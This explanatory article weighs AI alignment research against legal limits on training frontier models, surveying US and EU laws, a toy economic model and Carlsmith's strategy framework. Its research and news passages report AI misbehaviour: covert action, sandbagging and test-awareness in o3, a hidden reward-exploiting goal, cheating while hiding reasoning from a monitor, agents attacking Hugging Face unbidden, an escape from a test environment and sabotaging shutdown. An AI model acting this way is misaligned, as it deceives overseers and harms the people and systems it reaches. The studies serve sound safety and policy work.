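# Technical alignment research and legal limits on training dangerous AI models: substitutes or complements?

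## Alignment research and the kinds of legal limit on training

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. A legal limit on training is a legally binding rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on training an AI model above some threshold. Both respond to the worry that a company will build a system more capable than anyone knows how to control. Alignment researchers try to work out how to control such a system, while legislators who limit training try to keep developers from building one until someone knows how. Whether the two efforts help each other, hinder each other or make each other unnecessary matters to anyone deciding where to put money or a career. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of research and the kind of law.

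### What alignment researchers work on

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result can differ from what they wanted in ways that never show up in ordinary use. Alignment researchers therefore look for training methods that produce the intended behaviour, and for ways to inspect a finished model and find where training went wrong.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) is an example of research on training methods. In this experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave two OpenAI models written principles against covert action, such as hiding a mistake or secretly doing badly on a test, and trained them to reason through the principles before acting. Across a broad set of test situations, the rate of covert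 action in one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. The drop is hard to interpret because the trained model also remarked more often in its reasoning that someone was probably testing it, and a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal (exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers) and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could query the model but could not see its internals or training data, did not. This matters for drafting audit laws because an auditor's success can depend on what the developer lets the auditor see.

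Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model read this reasoning and flag cheating on programming tasks. It caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the first model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning that gave the cheating away, it learned to keep cheating while revealing less in its reasoning. These studies call for some caution because OpenAI and Anthropic sell the kind of model they examine, though each paper reports a weakness as well as a success.

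### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Its developer first pretrains it on a vast body of text and other data. The model, a network of up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, repeatedly predicts the next fragment of the data, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly after each error. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a person, another model or an automatic check grades the attempts. The training process then strengthens whatever behavior scored well. This stage turns a predictor of text into an assistant, and into an agent that can work through a long task by itself. The developer then tests the model, often uses it inside the company, and releases it.

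A developer can estimate training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, before starting. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that pretraining takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments in the data. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion fragments would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, performs 10^19 operations a second and would take 10^7 seconds, a little under four months. A regulator could make this calculation in advance from the order for chips and electricity. Legislators write their thresholds in FLOP mainly because compute can be calculated in advance, whereas capability can only be forecast until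 there is a model to test.

Developers apply reinforcement learning repeatedly to models they already have, so "the training run" may be a series of runs with no obvious start. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds up the compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the 10^26 threshold partway through its second stage.

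A law could therefore act before pretraining, before a further run on an existing model, before internal use, or before release. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent damage a model does before any customer has it. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office the same month, a backer of his bill complained that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

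### Five kinds of rule, and one test

A simple test sorts the proposals: can the rule stop a training run before it begins?

An outright prohibition can stop training runs above a threshold. A bill now before Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The sponsors' summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), defines the banned systems as those that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or could dominate humans. The ban covers development as well as deployment, so it applies to training. But its threshold is based on capability, which nobody can check before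 a model is trained. An official who wanted to stop a particular run before it started would have to rely on a forecast.

Conditional permission forbids a training run until the developer shows that it meets stated safety requirements, perhaps through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Its effect depends on whether the permission covers training or only deployment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the bill's central rule as no deployment without compliance. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a wide remit for the programme, from loss of control to "scheming behavior". But a developer could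 train any model it liked and have it examined afterwards, so this version of conditional permission does not limit training.

A waiting period requires a developer to announce a training run and then wait a fixed time before starting it. By itself, it can delay a run but not permanently prevent it. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and usually wait 30 days while the authorities decide whether to sue. None of the AI laws and bills described here includes a waiting period, which is a little surprising for such a mild and familiar measure.

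Disclosure and audit duties require developers to publish their safety procedures, report accidents or admit outside examiners. They don't give a regulator the power to refuse a training run, so a developer that complies can train any model. These duties may still change what companies do, because executives dislike publishing bad news and an audit can give a regulator grounds to act under some other power.

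Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, so it affects training only through what the developer expects to pay, and a developer cannot pay more than it is worth. Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a party that cannot pay for a whole loss has too little reason to avoid it, and an AI catastrophe could easily cost more than its developer is worth. Legislators can also reduce what developers expect to pay. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would free a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

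### The law in the autumn of 2026

No statute in force in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois lets an official refuse permission for a training run on safety grounds.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has the widest scope. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and it requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive during training. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to adopt safety measures or withdraw a model from the market. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing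 and development that come before a model goes on the market. The Commission can therefore keep a dangerous model from European customers, a strong commercial threat, but it cannot forbid anyone to train one.

The American state laws share a template that grew out of a stricter California bill. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have a written safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a means of full shutdown in place before they began initial training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, drops every condition on starting a training run; an analysis for the California State Assembly calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They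 must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. The duty to send these summaries is the first that SB 53 applies to a particular model, and it applies only after the developer has trained that model.

New York's lawmakers made a similar retreat. The RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it into line with California's law. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the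 general business law* (2026), repeals the earlier article and replaces it with disclosure duties.

Illinois then added a requirement for an annual audit by an independent third party, in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 7, 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The three state laws and the federal bill that would largely displace them compare as follows.

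| Measure | Status | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Outside audit | Filing needed before developing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | None | Yes, $1,000 for each day without it |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Annual | Yes |
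| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill in committee | 72 hours | Annual, with a further assessment at least every six months for the largest developers | Yes, $10,000 for each day without it |

The last column is only an apparent exception to the short answer, because its clauses work as a register. From the start of 2027, New York will forbid large developers to build, release or run a frontier model in the state unless they have filed an up-to-date disclosure statement. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same clause. Read literally, the clause bars training without a filing. But New York's statement contains only the company's names and addresses, its main owners and some contacts. The act lists no safety condition for a filing and no safety ground for rejecting one, and the penalty of $1,000 a day is trivial beside the cost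 of a frontier training run. A future legislature could turn the register into a licensing system by attaching real conditions to the same filing.

### The federal bill that could halt training

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. Most of the bill repeats the state template at federal level, but Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that this presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Imminent means present or impending, and catastrophic means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than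 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and could skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if the danger was too imminent to allow them. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary could then issue a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts each time. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Each order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, which makes it similar to a conditional limit. A large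 difference is that the government would have to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order, whereas under a conditional limit the developer has to make the case for safety.

On the bill's wording, such an order could stop a run before it begins only in some cases. The Secretary's power concerns a "frontier model", which the bill defines as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A wholly new model that exists only as a plan doesn't obviously fit, as a developer's lawyers would point out. But an order against an existing model would also cover any version that the developer made from it by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. Since developers commonly use old models to build new ones, such an order could block many runs in advance. It would still need an impending catastrophe to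 justify it. A general view that the next generation of models will be too dangerous, the view behind most calls for a limit on training, would not be enough.

Other clauses would narrow what governments can do. Federal officials, including the President, could limit a developer on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. Section 9 would bar new state obligations on frontier-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its definition of auditing includes requirements to obtain certification or approval as a condition of training, so a state probably could not license training runs through outside certifiers. The bill would also let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better algorithms let developers reach dangerous capabilities with compute below the threshold, only Congress could bring those models under the rules.

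The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, sounds more drastic but is narrower. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that large developers would have to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their systems and would have to obey emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security after incidents such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down. The remedies range from blocking accounts to full shutdown. The bill covers systems that a company already operates and offers to outside users, and does not affect whether the company may train new ones.

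None of this looks close to passing. WLRN reported in mid-September that the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections, and that Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI legislation could not be rushed. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### Voluntary pauses and advocacy

A company can also choose to stop training, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did with some of their runs in 2026. A voluntary pause binds nobody else, and the executives who began it can end it. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the White House accord of September 29, 2026 is also voluntary, and no court can enforce its signatories' commitments on internal controls and outside auditing. Those commitments resemble a disclosure and audit law, and they leave decisions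 about training to the companies.

Advocacy is the attempt to bring about a limit. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree, and proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed, but no such pause followed. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 replaced the fixed term with a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. As written, that is a very demanding conditional limit, whereas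 the Sanders bill has no condition under which the ban would end. A third open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came in July 2026 from employees of AI companies, who know the work first-hand and whose employers would be bound by any limit. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace. WLRN reported that the heads of OpenAI and xAI and the chair of Google DeepMind agreed with him, while President Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax".

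## What it means for research and legal limits to be substitutes or complements

Economists call two efforts complements when more of one raises the value of adding to the other, and substitutes when more of one lowers it. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on how firms organise themselves, gives complementarity much the same meaning and credits the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. The economic definition of substitutes is narrower than the everyday one, in which two things are substitutes if either will do the job.

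Let V(a, l) be the reduction in risk from an amount a of alignment research and an amount l of legal restraint. The value of a little more research is ∂V/∂a. The two efforts are complements where more legal restraint raises that value (∂²V/∂a∂l > 0) and substitutes where it lowers it (∂²V/∂a∂l < 0). For large steps, a test without calculus is that two things are complements if adopting both brings more than the sum of what each brings alone. *Technological and organizational capital* states this test for a firm's equipment and working practices.

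The relation is symmetrical, because the cross-derivative is the same in whichever order one differentiates. If a longer pause makes each researcher more useful, each additional researcher also makes the pause more useful. So someone who says that a pause would be wasted without good research has given a reason to want the pause once the research is good. Research and legal limits can both be well worth having even if they are substitutes, and if they are complements, either one can be wasted without the other.

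### Four questions that people run together

The definition above concerns the joint effect of alignment research and legal limits on risk. When people argue about whether the two help each other, they often mean one of three other things, and the answer can depend on which one they mean.

Research and legal limits can be strong complements in their effect on risk and still compete for money and people. A school needs both teachers and classrooms, and each is worth more with the other, but a district that spends its budget on buildings has less left for salaries. Similarly, a foundation that pays for ten alignment researchers can't spend the same money on ten lobbyists. The two efforts probably compete less for people than for money, since a gifted alignment researcher may be a poor lobbyist. How a donor should split a budget depends on costs and on what others already fund, as well as on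 whether the two efforts are substitutes or complements.

Research can also affect political support for limits. A reassuring result may persuade legislators that they needn't act, and an alarming one may persuade them that they must. Even if research and limits are complements in their effect on risk, more research could leave researchers with better methods but less time to apply them if each success reduces votes for limits. Critics who complain that safety research gives AI companies political cover are making a claim about this effect on support, which can be true whether research and limits are substitutes or complements in reducing risk.

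Research and legal limits also supply each other with information. Officials who run a conditional limit need tests that separate a safe training run from a dangerous one, and alignment researchers develop such tests. Someone would also have to work out sensible criteria for lifting an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. In turn, outside researchers could learn a good deal from audits and incident reports that a company would never publish by choice. Disclosure duties can therefore help research even where they don't affect the pace of training.

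### A small model of research and time

The following model is this reference's own illustration and comes from no published source. Suppose that alignment is a single problem, which researchers either solve before someone builds a dangerous system or fail to solve in time. They work at a rate r, they have a time t, and the problem has a difficulty D. If every unit of work has the same small chance of producing the solution, then the chance of solving alignment in time is

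P = 1 − exp(−rt/D).

If r is measured in researchers and t in years, D is the number of researcher-years that gives a 63% chance of success. More alignment research raises r, and a legal limit raises t, provided it delays the dangerous system.

The value of a little more research is ∂P/∂r = (t/D) exp(−rt/D). Differentiating again, this time with respect to t, gives (1/D) exp(−rt/D) − (rt/D²) exp(−rt/D), which simplifies to

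∂²P/∂r∂t = (1/D)(1 − rt/D) exp(−rt/D).

Only the middle bracket can be negative, so research and time are complements while rt is below D and substitutes once rt is above it. The sign depends on two opposing effects. The total amount of work is researchers multiplied by years, so each extra year adds more work when there are more researchers. But the problem only needs to be solved once, so extra work is worth less when a solution is already likely.

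Two years of work by 500 researchers is 1,000 researcher-years. If D is 10,000, a third year raises their chance of success by 4.4 percentage points. With 1,000 researchers, it would add 7.8 points, so the extra researchers make the third year more valuable. If D is only 500, the third year adds 8.6 points with 500 researchers but just 1.6 points with 1,000, because the larger group has very probably finished by then.

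Doubling r has the same effect as doubling t, because the two enter the formula in the same way.

| rt/D | P at the start | P after doubling one | P after doubling both | Sum of the two separate gains | Gain from doubling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 33.0% | 17.2 points | 23.5 points |
| 0.7 | 50.3% | 75.3% | 93.9% | 50.0 points | 43.6 points |
| 2 | 86.5% | 98.2% | 99.97% | 23.4 points | 13.5 points |

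When rt/D is 0.1, doubling both research and time raises the chance of success by more than the two separate gains added together, but when it is 0.7 or 2, doubling both adds less. At 0.7, a small increase in research still makes a small increase in time more valuable, but doubling both takes the work well into diminishing returns. For doublings, the switch from complements to substitutes comes at an rt/D of about 0.48, when the chance of success is only 38%.

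Nobody knows D, which may explain some of the disagreement. People who think alignment is very hard should see research and time as complements, while people who think it is nearly solved should see them as substitutes, and neither group need be wrong about the other premises. If 1,000 researcher-years are available, someone who gives even odds to D = 10,000 and D = 500 would estimate a 48.0% chance of success. Doubling either input raises this to 58.1%, and doubling both raises it to 66.5%, a gain slightly smaller than the two separate gains combined. So uncertainty about the difficulty doesn't automatically make research and time complements.

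Whether the two inputs count as complements also depends on how we measure the change in risk. At rt/D = 2, doubling one input makes failure about 7 times less likely, and doubling both makes it about 400 times less likely. Measured in factors like these, the inputs are complements everywhere in the model, so people can easily disagree about complements only because they are using different units. Percentage points seem the better measure here, since they show how far the probability of catastrophe falls.

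### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is that r may depend on the law. A limit could slow research if researchers need the models it forbids, or speed it up if companies move staff and chips to safety work while they wait. Because only the product rt counts, a law helps only if it lengthens the time by a larger factor than it slows the research. A law that doubles the time but halves the rate of research leaves the product unchanged.

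The model also assumes that the limit stops everyone. A developer in another country, or one working in secret, can build the dangerous system before the limit expires, so a law meant to delay the system by five years may delay it by only two. The model leaves out pandemics, nuclear war and the other dangers people face during the delay. And it assumes, optimistically, that companies would recognise a solution and use it.

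Companies also adjust to rules in ways that fixed values of r and t don't capture. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a game in which a regulator announces minimum levels of investment in safety, a general-purpose developer invests, and then specialist companies invest. A weak minimum can backfire, so a new law does not always increase t.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a fuller model in which safety is a matter of degree. A laboratory divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard is the chance of catastrophe each month. If H is the hazard added up over time, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. Safety research builds a stock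 of knowledge, and as that stock grows, it keeps halving the hazard.

In this model, part of the hazard comes from having an AI model of a given capability in use, and builds up month by month. The rest comes from each step to a stronger AI model. A pause stops the steps, but the AI models already in use remain dangerous. Gan compares a pause that gives all the computing power to customers with one that moves the computing power freed from capability research into safety research. Both pauses can last equally long, but only the second uses the time to improve protection. Pauses and safety research are therefore complements in the simplest sense, because the added time does little good without the research.

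Gan also asks when a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly hazard and a limit on the delay. In the numerical scenario, the last and most capable model would exceed the cap about 57 times over without protection, so researchers must halve its hazard about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, with all computing power in safety research, that takes at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may run 12 months late, which leaves 30 months in all. If safety research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises. (Above 57% a policy might still fail, because the laboratory also needs computing power for development.)

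These figures can't support a forecast, because they rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. But it still seems right that the delay a legal cap on danger would require depends on how well the research goes. That delay could be short or intolerably long, and the regulator has to write the rule before finding out which.

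### Carlsmith's three factors

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats research and restraint as parts of one strategy. Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, names three factors that determine whether a civilisation avoids losing control of AI: safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely; risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is; and capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

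Carlsmith uses a simplified picture of a single developer to explain how safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint fit together. The "capability frontier" is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed, and the "safety range" extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and restraint keeps the frontier from crossing that edge. He compares this to exploring a dark cave coated in toxic slime, with a heat-lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to reveal it, and the self-control not to walk on until the way is clear.

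Alignment research and legal limits don't match the factors one for one. Training a model against covert action is safety progress, while auditing a model for a hidden goal is mostly risk evaluation. Carlsmith notes that the two overlap because making a system safe and knowing whether it is safe are closely related. Legal limits are one form of capability restraint, along with a company's own caution, voluntary agreements, shortages of chips or money, and public boycotts. A country could therefore have a lot of restraint without a law, and could still have very little after passing one.

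The formula for P assumes that everyone knows when the problem is solved, and treating risk evaluation separately corrects this weakness. A developer with excellent methods but no way to check them might stop when it could safely continue, or continue when it should stop. Better evaluation makes restraint more precise, and restraint gives the developer a chance to act on a bad evaluation result.

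Whether research and limits are substitutes also depends on the goal. If the goal is to keep today's frontier inside the safety range, they look like substitutes, because a developer can either extend the range or hold back the frontier. Carlsmith distinguishes two acceptable outcomes. In "victory", people avoid losing control of AI and gain the main benefits of superintelligence. In "costly non-failure", they avoid losing control but give up some of those benefits. Restraint alone could in principle achieve costly non-failure, but victory requires both enough safety progress to bring superintelligence inside the range and enough restraint to wait until then. So two people who agree on all the facts about AI may disagree about whether research and limits are substitutes, because one wants superintelligence eventually and the other doesn't.

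AI systems may come to do much of the work on all three factors. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith discusses automated alignment research, which is done largely by AI systems, and AI tools for testing models and for monitoring chips under an international agreement. He still wants restraint if automated research succeeds, because if the problem is hard, the researchers, human or AI, would need as much time as they could get. In the small model, automation raises r, which makes extra time more valuable if D is large enough.

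Early and late pauses in AI development can also be substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if governments will tolerate only a certain amount of delay, because a pause now leaves less for later. Carlsmith considers this possibility but can easily imagine that they are complements, because an early pause could build the institutions and alliances that make a later one easier. There is little direct evidence either way, since no government has yet imposed such a pause.

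In his later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith argues that some delay would probably be worthwhile in a well-coordinated world, and he supports serious effort towards restraint in the actual world. But he rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical work and campaign only for restraint. He adds in a note that technical work can help make the case for restraint, which is a point about political support, while his main argument is about how technical work and restraint together affect risk.

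### Four hard cases

If every government permanently banned superintelligence and nobody cheated, the ban would be a substitute for alignment research, which could not reduce the risk of losing control of a superintelligence any further. But a ban with a 3% chance of collapsing each year has a 46% chance of collapsing within twenty years, and if it collapsed, people would badly want whatever alignment research they had done in the meantime. Carlsmith expects restraint to be imperfect and treats a global pause as a transitional stage. He also thinks that never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake. Supporters of a permanent ban such as the Sanders bill presumably disagree, and alignment research could not settle that dispute, because it is about whether the benefits of superintelligence are worth having.

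If researchers had already solved alignment, P would be 1. Neither more research nor more time would add anything, so research and legal limits would be neither complements nor substitutes. A law could still be useful, because some developers might not use the method that works. A rule that forbids training without the proven method becomes more valuable as the method improves, and the method protects more people when the law makes every developer adopt it. That makes them complements again, though the law now secures compliance instead of giving researchers time. Officials would also have to know that the problem was solved. A result like that of the o3 experiment, where better behaviour came with more remarks about being tested, would leave them unsure whether to lift a conditional limit.

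The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, hold that people at present levels of intelligence should not be attempting alignment. Carlsmith reports that their strategy is to start with a global pause, then enhance human intelligence, and only then have the enhanced people do alignment research. If they are right, present researchers contribute nothing to r, and doubling their number would not reduce risk with or without a pause. Present research and a pause are then neither substitutes nor complements. But a pause and *future* research are very strong complements, because the enhanced researchers will never exist unless the pause lasts long enough for enhancement to work. Carlsmith expects most biological routes to take more than a decade. MIRI's leaders still think alignment research is necessary, but they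 think it needs different people and that a pause is the only way to get them.

Few people can be certain that present researchers have no chance of solving the problem. Let s be the probability that they can solve it at all, so that P = s(1 − exp(−rt/D)). A small s reduces the value of both research and time, but it doesn't change the point at which they go from complements to substitutes. Carlsmith makes a similar argument in his reply to MIRI. He says that giving up on technical work makes sense for someone highly confident that humanity survives only with a ban lasting several decades, but he doesn't think the evidence justifies such confidence.

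Finally, a ban could forbid the research along with the training. Then r is zero, and in the small model P is zero however long the ban lasts. If researchers could do half their experiments under the ban, the ban would have to double the time to break even. So two bans of the same length can have opposite effects on P, depending on what they exempt. Carlsmith argues that a regime of restraint should allow alignment research on real AI systems and allow the next stage of development to be approved once it is safe enough. He concedes that a complete stop is simpler and might still be worth having if any further progress were dangerous enough. Some alignment experiments also help developers learn how to build more capable systems, which is a reason for a strict ban to cover them.

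The drafting problem already arises in Congress with the FRONTIER Act. An emergency order under the act could cover internal use of a model, which is how a developer's alignment researchers study it. A broadly worded order would stop their research too, possibly when they most needed to find out what had gone wrong. Exempting safety experiments would avoid this, but it would leave a model the government considered an imminent danger running inside the company.

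## The argument that legal limits give alignment research time

The main argument for a legal limit on training is that alignment researchers need more time than competing companies will leave them. It has four premises:

1. Making highly capable AI safe takes time.
2. Without restraint, developers may build dangerous systems before researchers finish that work.
3. A limit delays dangerous capability by more than it delays the safety work.
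4. People will spend the extra time on safety.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. Even if AI is obviously dangerous, a law could fail to help alignment research, for instance by stopping safety researchers along with everyone else, or by giving companies two extra years that they spend on advertising instead.

Carlsmith thinks that people who argue about restraint sometimes fail to face this basic reasoning squarely. He argues that if a critic admits that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down, then refusing to slow down amounts to a plan to die in those cases. That is a little unfair to critics who think a slowdown would bring on other disasters, and he concedes in a note that the two dangers trade off. But he is right that the argument holds even if catastrophe is improbable, as long as it is likely enough that a government should be able to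 stop if the evidence gets worse. He calls creating that ability "building the brakes".

### Whether dangerous capability could come first

Nobody knows how long alignment research will take, so the claim that it takes time rests mostly on how it has gone so far. In the o3 experiment, for example, researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the model suspecting it was being tested. Answering such questions takes more experiments, some of which depend on the results of others. The simple model of research and time leaves this out because it counts only the product of researchers and years. If a team must train a model, study it, and then use the findings to train another, doubling the team won't halve the time. An extra year may then be worth more than the formula implies.

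Automation could greatly shorten alignment research, though AI systems would also need time to do it. Carlsmith considers human researchers too scarce and too slow for the harder versions of the problem, which is one of his main reasons for wanting AI systems to do the research.

Evidence grew in 2026 that AI capabilities may advance faster than alignment research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' capabilities and risks, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. Alignment research may have sped up too, but researchers have no agreed unit for measuring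 its progress, so it's difficult to know whether it is falling behind or by how much.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gives two reasons for thinking the danger is close. He writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems help to build the next generation. He also points to the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation to support this. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution, though it would lose sales if governments acted on his advice.

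The second premise is only that dangerous capability *may* come first, so someone who doubts such forecasts and puts the chance at one in ten can still accept it. How much delay that chance justifies is a separate question that depends on what researchers can do with each extra year.

### How much time a limit could add

The third premise depends partly on limits sparing safety work, and a restriction can easily slow that work down, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how, after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. Alignment researchers who study agents do this kind of work. OpenAI then built a more restricted way to execute code, assessed individual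 workloads before letting them resume, and prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments. A significant number of workloads were still waiting in mid-August.

A legislature can't review a company's research jobs one at a time, so it would need a broad rule that still spares most safety work. A limit on new training runs above a compute threshold does this fairly well, because researchers keep the models they already have. Carlsmith notes that if AI systems are to do the research, the rules must also leave enough computing power to run them and allow access to models capable enough for the job.

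The argument also depends on how long a limit can hold back capability. Most proposals control chips, but better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If the leading developers stopped, a rogue developer with a tenth of their compute would need 3.3 halvings to catch up, which would take a little over two years at that rate. With a hundredth of their compute, it would need twice as many, or about four and a half years.

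These figures are rough. Across the confidence interval, the developer with a tenth of the compute could need anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years to catch up. Algorithmic progress might also slow under a limit, because fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have fewer chips for experiments. It might speed up if AI systems did more of the research. Regulators could lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, but it would eventually cover ordinary uses of computers.

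Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries controlling compute could be reasonably confident of delaying potentially world-ending systems for at least a few years, and possibly considerably longer. He doubts that it could do so for decades, because governments can inspect data centres far more easily than they can inspect what people know about algorithms. He also expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research. If so, a limit that eventually fails could still provide much of the benefit.

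### When delay is worth its cost

Delay does harm even when everyone obeys the limits. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and protect civilisation against pandemics and war, then each year without it, people die who might have lived, and civilisation stays exposed to those threats for longer.

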